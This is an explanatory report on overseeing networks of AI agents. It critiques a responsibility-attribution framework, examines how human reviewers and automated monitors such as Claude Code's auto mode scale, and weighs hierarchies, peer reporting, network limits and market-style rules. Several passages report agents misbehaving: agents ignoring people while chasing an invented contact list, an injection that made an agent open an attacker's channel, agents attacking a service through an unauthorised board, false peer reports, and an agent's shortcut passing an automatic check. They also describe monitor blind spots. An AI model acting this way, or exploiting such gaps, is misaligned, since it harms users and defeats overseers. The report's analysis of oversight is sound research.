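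The full framework had fewer violations than unsupervised PPO in 96 percent of the combinations, and the difference was statistically significant in 86 percent. The median reduction was a modest 11.9 percent, so a group that had been breaking the norm in 50 percent of steps would still break it in about 44 percent. Welfare, the agents' average reward, changed by a median of 0.4 percent.

When some agents were faulty, the framework took a median of 71 steps to detect a violation, and the middle half of delays ranged from 39 to 177 steps. It searches only the most recent 25 steps for an agent to correct, so by the time it raises a typical alarm, the actions that started the problem are outside that window. The framework can still identify an agent that keeps misbehaving, but it could easily miss one that acted once and set off a reaction among the others.

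With 10 percent of agents faulty, the agent with the highest responsibility score was faulty in 97 percent of the cases in which the framework produced a score. A random guess would have been right about 10 percent of the time. The methods tested on the Who&When benchmark of failed teams are much less accurate.

The simulated task was probably much easier, though. The faulty agents that Alqithami describes always asked for the maximum amount, so they stood out. The paper's theory also allows for hostile agents that know the alarm threshold and stay just below it, and these would be harder to identify. Ranking one faulty agent first still leaves the others to be found, which means nine more in a group of 100 with 10 percent faulty.

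### A gain that shrinks as the group grows

The next table shows the share of steps with a violation and the average reward in the resource game with no faulty agents.

| Agents | Unsupervised PPO | Full framework | Fixed clamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52.0%, 12.896 | 41.1%, 12.918 | 0%, 13.000 |
| 50 | 75.4%, 2.449 | 62.6%, 2.475 | 0%, 2.600 |
| 100 | 70.6%, 1.159 | 63.4%, 1.173 | 0%, 1.300 |

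The framework reduced violations by about 21 percent with 10 agents, 17 percent with 50 and 10 percent with 100. In separate runs, the reduction was 6.2 percent with 200 agents and 1.5 percent with 500.

One possible reason is that the framework corrects only the agents with the highest scores. If it corrected three agents after each alarm, it would reach 30 percent of a group of ten but only 0.6 percent of a group of 500. With no faulty agents to single out, the rest of the group would continue to break the norm. The responsibility scores may also become less informative as the number of possible chains between agents grows. The published results do not distinguish between these explanations, which have different remedies. An operator could solve the first problem by correcting more agents at once, but that would worsen the second, because more corrections would go to the wrong agents.

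The framework also made allocations slightly less equal in the larger groups. The Gini index, which is 0 when everyone gets the same and approaches 1 when one agent gets everything, rose from 0.141 to 0.156 with 50 agents and from 0.159 to 0.167 with 100. With 10 agents it fell from 0.206 to 0.203.

### Patches worked and penalties did not

The reduced versions of the framework make it possible to see which parts mattered. These are the results for ten agents:

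| Version | Steps with a violation |
|---|---|
| Unsupervised PPO | 52.0% |
| Detection only | 52.0% |
| Penalties only | 52.0% |
| Everything except attribution | 52.0% |
| Patches only | 41.1% |
| Full framework | 41.1% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from patching agents' policies, and almost none came from penalties. The theorem is about penalties, so the simulations do not support it even where they show an improvement. The results for penalties alone contradict Alqithami's conclusion that penalties proportional to responsibility are enough to limit violations.

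The fines may have failed because they were too small. In these runs, the game's own fine for a violation was 0.2, while each extra unit that an agent received was worth at least 1. An agent that gained even a quarter of a unit by breaking the norm still made a net gain. Unless the framework's penalties were much larger than the game's own fine, a learning agent had no reason to change. A patch, by contrast, blocks the action whether or not the agent would profit from it.

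Removing attribution also removed the whole gain, apparently because the framework then had no agents to patch. This design therefore needed attribution, but the result does not show that the responsibility scores were correct. A better test would compare them with simpler ways of choosing which agents to patch, such as at random or by largest request. If patching the largest requesters worked equally well, the log, links and chains would add nothing to the correction, although the log might still help auditors.

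Detection without correction achieved nothing, unsurprisingly, because the simulation included no person to respond to the alarms. Language-model agents that are supposed to respond themselves show a similar problem. *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) followed agents running on GPT-5.4 from the moment something went wrong to the end of the task. With an existing method called GPTSwarm, agents reported serious failures in 95.2 percent of cases and kept track of the affected work in 95.0 percent, but they intervened effectively in only 32.5 percent, and 37.8 percent of the tasks ended as intended. A new method that gave agents explicit responsibility for work they delegated or accepted raised effective intervention to 67.0 percent and completed tasks to 65.4 percent, though agents still noticed far more problems than they solved.

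### Why the fixed clamp did better

The clamp had no violations at any group size and the highest average reward in every row. The absence of violations is partly by design, because the clamp enforces the limit that defines a violation. But the patches are also meant to keep agents within that limit. The part of the framework that worked is therefore a clamp applied to some agents after a delay, while the simpler method clamps every agent from the start.

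The clamp's higher reward does not mean that the agents produced more. With $N$ agents and a share $V$ of steps with a violation, the average reward in every row of the table is

$$\frac{130}{N} - 0.2\,V$$

The scheduler always handed out all 100 units, so each agent received an average of $100/N$, and the bonus for the group's average adds $30/N$. The methods' scores differ only because of how many fines the agents received. With ten agents, the framework's score is 13 − 0.2 × 0.411 = 12.918.

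Oversight left welfare almost unchanged, but this is weak evidence that oversight generally reduces welfare only slightly. No method in the table could have reduced the group's output, because the scheduler handed out the full supply whatever the agents had learned. With ten agents, a violation at every step would have lowered the average reward by at most 1.5 percent. The loss from oversight, which is measured without counting harm, is therefore exactly zero in this game.

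The test also had no frozen run, so nobody can calculate the adaptive benefit or the share of it that the framework retained. There is little reason to expect a large benefit in this game, since the agents learned only to compete for a fixed supply. An operator of such a system should just use the clamp.

A fairer test of the framework would need a game in which learning produces something worth keeping. Suppose the agents could discover ways to get more work out of each unit, and the best method sometimes required one agent to hold 70 units briefly. A clamp at 60 would stop them from discovering that method. The framework might too, because its norms are fixed at deployment and its patches would block the same requests. Only a comparison of free, frozen, clamped and selectively corrected agents could show whether selective correction is worth its extra complexity.

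### Figures that do not agree

Some numbers in the paper's theory section conflict with its main results. The theory section reports a median detection delay of 9 steps, with 95 percent of delays at 17 steps or less, and presents this as confirmation of the mathematics, but the median in the main experiments was 71 steps. The theory section also reports violations in only 6 percent of steps for ordinary learners and 19 percent when 5 percent of the agents are faulty. In the main resource-game results, the full framework left violations in 41 to 63 percent of steps even with no faulty agents.

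The more favourable figures appear to come from an earlier set of 360 runs. Alqithami also reported welfare gains of 12 to 18 percent in that set, whereas the median change in the later experiment was 0.4 percent. The later, larger experiment is the better guide.

Some of the formulas are also wrong. The formula for the smallest sufficient penalty gives 0.29 in the example with a ceiling of 31 percent, although a penalty of 0.2 already produces that ceiling. This error is harmless, since it only makes the penalty larger than the theorem requires. The error in the proof about false alarms is more serious. The formula there lowers the alarm threshold when alarms are too frequent, which would cause still more alarms and contradicts how the paper describes the method elsewhere.

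The estimates of resource use contain errors in both directions. Alqithami calculates that a log for 100 agents over a million steps would take up 492 megabytes, but the paper's formula gives about 6.6 gigabytes. That is about 40 percent of the 16 gigabytes of memory on the intended machines, not 3 percent. The estimate of 79 kilobytes of data per step is too high and should be about 6 kilobytes. The framework might still be practical at this size, but the published figures are not a safe basis for planning.

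An earlier conference paper, Alqithami's *Adaptive Accountability in Networked Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), describes the same general design without the theorem. According to its abstract, the framework prevented harmful collusion or hoarding in more than 90 percent of configurations, in tests with up to 100 agents. The published table covers only groups of 10 and 50 agents, lists rewards and inequality but not violations, and has no unsupervised group for comparison, so readers cannot use it to check the claim.

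The table's results also vary in ways that are hard to explain. With 50 agents and no redistribution of resources, raising the fine from 0.05 to 0.20 increased the average reward from 24.53 to 134.55 when agents saw only their local surroundings. When they also received some information about the whole system, the same change reduced the average reward from 164.80 to 4.28.

All the evidence about violations comes from simulated games. Alqithami also describes the software for a working system, including databases, signed messages and patches that load in about 12 milliseconds, and gives processing times for individual components. These times are evidence that the parts could run quickly enough, but not that the whole system would make real agents behave better. Alqithami acknowledges that agents that can forge log messages might defeat the design, and leaves trials in power grids, hospitals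 and financial trading to future work.

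## Whether oversight keeps up as networks grow

One person can read every request that ten agents make, but not every request from a thousand. Overseers of large networks face three separate limits: attention (how much activity they can examine properly), visibility (how much of it they have access to), and reach (which agents they can stop or correct). A company may have complete logs that nobody has time to read, and hiring more reviewers would help. More reviewers would not help a regulator that knows prices across a market are too high but has no power to stop any seller's algorithm.

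### How many reviewers a thousand agents would need

Suppose 1,000 agents each take 50 consequential actions an hour, such as making a payment or changing a shared file. If one person can review 60 actions an hour, reviewing all 50,000 would take about 830 people, almost as many as there are agents.

Reviewing a random 1 percent of the actions would take only eight or nine people. That is enough to estimate how often single actions are harmful, but it works badly for a harm that consists of many actions. If reviewers see a share $p$ of all actions and a harmful pattern has $k$ parts, then

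$$P(\text{at least one part}) = 1-(1-p)^k$$

$$P(\text{at least two parts}) = 1-(1-p)^k-kp(1-p)^{k-1}$$

Reviewers who check a random 1 percent of actions have an 18 percent chance of seeing any part of a 20-action pattern and a 1.7 percent chance of seeing at least two parts. Seeing two parts matters because a single part, such as a request for 11 units of a shared resource, may look harmless. An even chance of seeing two would require reviewing about 8 percent of all actions, which would take around 70 people. The two actions would then probably go to different reviewers, who might never compare them. Random sampling is better at finding patterns that persist. If the same pattern occurs every hour, a 1 percent sample has about an even chance of including two parts from the same hour at least once in a 40-hour week.

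A minute per action is also optimistic if the reviewer has to understand how the agents arrived at it. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, describe a test in which five agents worked together to find which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

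### How people supervise agents in practice

Most of the field evidence comes from programmers, who were the first to use agents heavily. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions, many of them with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent run without approving any of its actions in about 20 percent of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions behind them, this rose to more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. (A turn is a stretch of work between the agent's starting and stopping.)

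Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but the interruption rate does not show whether people interrupt at the right moments. Users most often interrupted to provide missing technical context or corrections (32 percent), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17 percent). These users were mostly trying to get the work done well rather than watching for danger.

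People were also less involved in harder work. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, a person had some involvement in 87 percent of the actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on the most complex. Both figures are upper bounds, because the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

A later experiment tested whether people notice danger when they do review actions. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research company gave coding work to 1,053 paid testers and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6 percent of these commands overall, with the rate falling from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. They were not working on their own projects, so they may have had less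 reason to be careful.

Real users don't appear to be much stricter. They approve 97 percent of permission requests, but most of those are probably for safe commands. The same users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents. The difference suggests that people pay more attention to a few important decisions than to a long series of small ones, although plans may simply contain more to disagree with.

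Inattention makes the sampling problem much worse. Reviewers who see 1 percent of actions have an 18 percent chance of seeing at least one part of a 20-action pattern. If they recognise only 13.6 percent of the dangerous actions they see, their chance of detecting any part of the pattern falls to 2.7 percent. The lower figure assumes that every part is as obviously dangerous as the planted command.

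Checking only the finished work can miss problems too. Passi and Singh observed a biology laboratory that was testing coding agents. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off by averaging each fly's speed and then averaging across the group. It used one fly's data instead. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer passed the automatic check, and the researchers found the mistake only by examining how the agent had worked.

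In another task, an agent had to work out from video when each of a fly's legs was on the ground. A researcher plotted the positions of the left and right front legs, which should alternate when a fly walks. A glance at the plot could reveal serious errors in the analysis, but might not reveal labels that were off by a single video frame. Passi and Singh argue that overseers need simple cues like this more than they need complete logs. Overseers who can't tell when to intervene get little use from a pause button. The fieldwork shows how supervision fails but doesn't measure how often this happens.

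Some users already supervise several agents by checking on them only occasionally. An engineer in Anthropic's customer story *Running auto mode in production* usually runs three or four sessions at once and checks on them when needed, but goes back to reviewing each action when the work affects other teams. At four agents per person, a network of 1,000 agents would need 250 supervisors. This is far fewer than 830 only because nobody would examine most of the actions.

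### Who can see a harm and who can stop it

The overseer's attention is the main limit on oversight only when the overseer has access to the whole network. Reid and colleagues divide networks into three tiers, according to the rules that all the interacting agents share.

| Tier | Who can see a group-level harm | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation runs every agent | The organisation, if it combines its agents' records | The organisation |
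| Several organisations follow shared rules | A shared platform or monitor, while each member sees only its own agents | Each member for its own agents, and the platform for everyone if the rules allow it |
| Open environment with no common authority | Often nobody | Each organisation for its own agents, and nobody for the whole network |

An organisation that runs all the agents can still be slow to act, even when it has only a few to watch and the power to stop them. Reid and colleagues describe an incident in AI Village, an experiment in which agents had their own computers and shared a group chat and files. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event when one of them, running on OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent created an empty file with the list's name, and the rest took it as proof that the list existed. They searched for the list for four days, even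 though people repeatedly told them it did not exist. Each agent wasted more than eight hours before a person ended the search.

A larger group can also create channels that its operator did not plan to monitor. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, used an unauthorised message board. At one item a minute, one person would need about 29 working weeks to read its 70,000 messages and files.

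In the second tier, each organisation sees a different part of what happened. Suppose several shops use pricing agents in one online marketplace. Each shop has its own agent's records, but only the marketplace can compare everyone's prices and suspend several sellers at once. Reid and colleagues recommend a shared identity system and a shared log for tracing a chain of events across companies. Each company signs the log's records of its own agents' actions, which commits it to that account.

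An instruction can also reach an agent too late. In one of Reid and colleagues' examples, a company authorises an agent to spend $20,000 on servers, then realises during the negotiations that it meant $10,000. It corrects the limit in its own system, but the agent checked the limit only at the start and agrees to a price above the new one. The company cannot undo the purchase alone because the seller now has a claim too. Checking the limit again just before the purchase would prevent this, and a cooling-off period would give the company time to cancel.

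In open environments, an organisation may not know who runs the agents it deals with, or even whether it is dealing with an agent. Reid and colleagues cite security researchers who could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The companies that supply the models see only part of the activity. Anthropic, for instance, cannot reliably tell which requests from its customers' software come from the same agent, which makes groups of agents even harder to recognise.

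*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes getting some of this information from the companies that provide computing power and online tools, because agents depend on them even when nobody runs the whole network. This would make more activity visible, but it could reduce privacy and concentrate power in those companies. The paper also cautions that visibility alone is not enough to manage the risks.

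An organisation can enter the open tier without deciding to. If a customer's message persuades a company's agent to follow a link and continue the conversation on another service, the agent is then acting where none of the company's arrangements with its partners apply. Reid and colleagues report that the security company Zenity Labs demonstrated a version of this, using hidden instructions to make an agent open a new chat channel and accept messages from an attacker.

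### Automated monitors

A program can check every action, however many there are. In the experiment with paid testers, Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 percent of the same dangerous commands, and it did not get worse as sessions got longer. The company has since made such checks the default for most individual and team users of Claude Code.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version of the system. The agent can edit files inside the user's project without a check, and can also take actions that change nothing, such as reading a file. For riskier actions, a language model reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve something dangerous. A fast first stage flags suspicious actions, and a slower second stage re-examines them. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session,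 the system stops the agent and asks a person.

The first stage alone blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4 percent. In the network of 1,000 agents, that reduces wrongly blocked actions from 4,250 to 200 an hour. But the second stage let through more of the dangerous actions. Among 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the share that the system missed rose from 6.6 to 17 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

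If one in every 10,000 actions in the network is dangerous, there are five dangerous actions an hour. A monitor that misses 17 percent of them would let through about 20 a day, while people who miss 86 percent would let through about 104. Automated review is therefore a large improvement on inattentive human review, although Anthropic is comparing its own product with its users. Automated review is not necessarily better than a careful expert, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

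A monitor that evaluates one action at a time can miss what a group is doing. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), a language model rated every step the agents took. Agents responded to information that others had left in a shared store, although nobody had told them to coordinate, and the monitor never raised an alert. The study was not about harmful coordination, so the lack of an alert was not necessarily a mistake, but an operator who relied on alerts would not have known that the agents were sharing information.

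Monitors can also have the same blind spots as the agents they watch. If a monitor missed 11 percent of dangerous actions at random, it would almost certainly detect at least one in a harmful pattern of 20. But if all 20 were of a kind the monitor did not recognise, it would miss every one. This is a particular risk in large networks, where many agents may be copies of one model. Reid and colleagues recommend using models from different companies, but note that AI Village already used such a mixture and the false belief still spread.

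When agents share a known limit, a monitor can watch the total they request. That total is a single number whether there are ten agents or 1,000, so watching it takes hardly any more work as the network grows. The monitor also does not need to recognise suspicious actions. However, the operator needs to know which total matters and obtain every agent's figures.

Other proposals aim to detect group behaviour that nobody has defined in advance. One, called coordination transparency, would log interactions between agents, monitor them live, provide ways to intervene and limit what the agents can do together. OwnYourAI, a consultancy, points out in a summary that an audit of individual pricing decisions would miss market-wide effects like the one at petrol stations that all used pricing software. It also acknowledges that regulators often lack the technical expertise to oversee multi-agent systems.

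*Distributional AGI Safety*, by Tomašev and colleagues, concerns a related risk, that specialised agents can together do something dangerous that none of them can do alone. Reid and colleagues describe the proposed response as a monitor that would map which agents influence which others and look for places where capabilities are becoming concentrated. A platform that all the agents use could draw such a map, but open environments lack the necessary infrastructure. Neither proposal has yet been shown to prevent harm in a large deployed network.

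### Sending the riskiest actions to people

If automated checks handle routine actions, people can concentrate on the rest. Foster similarly treats overseeing agents as more a problem of allocating attention than of giving commands. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million actions by its customers' agents, only 0.8 percent appeared to be irreversible. If the same share applied to the 50,000 actions an hour in the example, seven people could review every irreversible one. The real share would probably be higher, because the example counts only consequential actions. At 8 percent, reviewing them would take 67 people.

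Reid and colleagues recommend capping each reviewer's workload and slowing the agents down or adding reviewers when requests exceed the cap. They also suggest planting known errors among the requests to measure how many the reviewers catch. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers was a test of this kind, and its results suggest that an organisation should not assume its reviewers are effective.

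Sorting actions by risk works poorly when the harm is the sum of many low-risk actions. If ten agents gradually overdraw a resource by each asking for one more unit at a time, none of their requests would reach a reviewer. An operator could add a trigger based on the group's total requests. When the total passes 95 units, for example, the system could send all the recent increases to one person, who would see the pattern.

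### Supervisors, peers and shared incident reports

Large organisations manage people through layers of supervisors, and agents could be supervised the same way. If each supervisor watches ten agents or ten lower supervisors, a network of 1,000 agents needs 100 supervisors at the first level, ten at the second and one at the top. The top supervisor receives only ten reports, no matter how busy the agents are.

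The disadvantage of having several levels of supervision is that each can lose information. If each of three levels recognises and acts on 90 percent of the serious problems that reach it, only about 73 percent get through all three. A harm spread thinly across many groups may also look insignificant to each first-level supervisor. To detect it, someone has to add up the groups' figures, and the reports have to include the right ones.

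Passing work down a hierarchy creates another risk, because a lower agent may treat any instruction from above as authorised. Claude Code therefore checks a task when one agent delegates it to another, while it can still compare the task with what the user asked for. It checks again when the results come back, in case the second agent was misled by something it read. If the second check finds a problem, the system adds a warning to the results but still delivers them. Anthropic did not separately measure how well these checks work.

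Peer oversight grows with the network, since each new agent is another potential observer, but adding peers alone is not a reliable safeguard. Early warnings from honest agents greatly reduced cheating in Vaid's experiments, but agents in other simulations filed false reports to remove their rivals. Agents can also be poor judges of one another. Reid and colleagues cite a study in which adding one persuasive, hostile agent to a debate reduced the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. In a benchmark based on the party game Werewolf, agents in the deceiving role won 70 percent of games, although the game is roughly balanced for competent human players.

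Shared incident reports help organisations learn about failures that each of them rarely sees. If a certain failure happened at each company once every five years, a single company would have little chance to study it, but 50 companies that shared their reports would have about ten cases a year. The payments network Swift tested a similar approach in 2025 with thirteen banks, which improved fraud detection by sharing patterns but not customers' data.

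For AI agents, this kind of data is still scarce. Public databases mostly record harms that have already become news, and companies don't report the failures they find and fix internally because they worry about their reputations. Reid and colleagues suggest that organisations with shared rules make reporting compulsory. In open environments, organisations can only agree to report voluntarily. In either case, reporting is more useful for preventing later failures than for stopping one already under way.

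### Fewer connections and smaller groups

Actions grow in proportion to the number of agents, but possible connections grow much faster. A group of $N$ agents contains

$$\frac{N(N-1)}{2}$$

pairs, which is 45 for ten agents and 499,500 for 1,000. Suppose an operator divides the 1,000 agents into 100 groups of ten, and lets one agent in each group communicate with its counterparts in the others. There are then 4,500 pairs within groups and 4,950 between them, a reduction of 98 percent. The operator can also cut off a group by blocking a single agent.

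This would cause the agents to lose some discoveries, since a useful idea would have to pass through two gateways to reach another group. Fewer links also do not guarantee containment. Cheating sometimes spread in Vaid's networks even though each agent saw the work of only six others. Agents can also affect one another without exchanging messages. The false belief in AI Village spread through a file, and 1,000 agents that draw on one resource can exhaust it even if none can communicate.

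An operator can also limit the size of the network. Reid and colleagues recommend capping how many agents can run at once and how many resources they can use, and setting time limits after which an agent shuts down unless someone renews it. When an operator stops an agent that has delegated work to others, the order should reach those agents too. Otherwise, they may keep running with nobody in charge.

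The benefit of Alqithami's framework almost disappeared in groups of 500 agents, which is some evidence that smaller groups are easier to oversee. Dividing 500 agents into 50 groups might not restore the benefit, because the groups would still share the same supply.

### Overseeing agents as societies oversee markets

Institutions oversee stock markets and large companies through rules, records, audits and penalties, without reviewing every trade or decision or understanding every participant. Reid and colleagues point out that organisations have long coordinated imperfect people by limiting each person's permissions, preventing anyone from both proposing and approving an important action, and checking suppliers before relying on them. Much of this could extend to agents. In the simulated market in *Institutional AI*, for instance, published rules with automatic penalties greatly reduced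 collusion, although a written ban had not.

The main objection is that agents may act too fast for oversight to keep up. In the "flash crash" of 2010, US shares temporarily lost about $1 trillion in value, and automated trading contributed to the fall. Reid and colleagues describe how something similar could happen in ordinary shopping. In their example, an energy company cuts its price slightly, and thousands of customers' agents switch to it at the same moment. The company raises its price in response to the surge in demand, so all the agents leave for the next-cheapest company, which then does the same. Each agent gets its customer a good deal, but together they make the market unstable.

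Suppose a harmful behaviour starts with one agent and the number affected doubles every minute. It would reach 1,000 agents in about ten minutes, so a person who needs 15 minutes to understand the problem would be too late. An automatic stop set to act at 50 affected agents would do so in under six minutes. A compulsory delay that makes each doubling take an hour would give people about ten hours before the behaviour reached 1,000 agents.

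Institutions can deal with fast failures if they decide in advance what will trigger a stop or where to impose a delay. Stock exchanges already use automatic stops. But an automatic stop works only for a harm that somebody has thought to measure, and delays remove some of the benefit of using agents. A false alarm can also be expensive because it interrupts everyone.

Institutions also depend on knowing whom to penalise. The threat of dismissal can deter an employee, but not an agent that can disappear and return under another name. Penalties have to reach the agent's owner, which requires reliable identification. Reid and colleagues compare the situation with the early web, where secure connections became nearly universal after Let's Encrypt began to issue free certificates automatically. No equivalent exists for agents. There is also no established way to halt a failure that crosses several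 platforms, and a platform that tried might be liable for the interruption. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, a memo based on a 2026 workshop, likewise concludes that current frameworks are not equipped for system-wide risks.

The comparison with markets is therefore most convincing when agents interact through a platform that can identify its members, measure the harm and suspend trading. It is weak for open environments, which currently lack all three capabilities. Speed also matters less for gradual harms. If agents take months to overdraw a resource or raise prices, courts and regulators have time to respond, provided someone is collecting the data that would reveal the harm.
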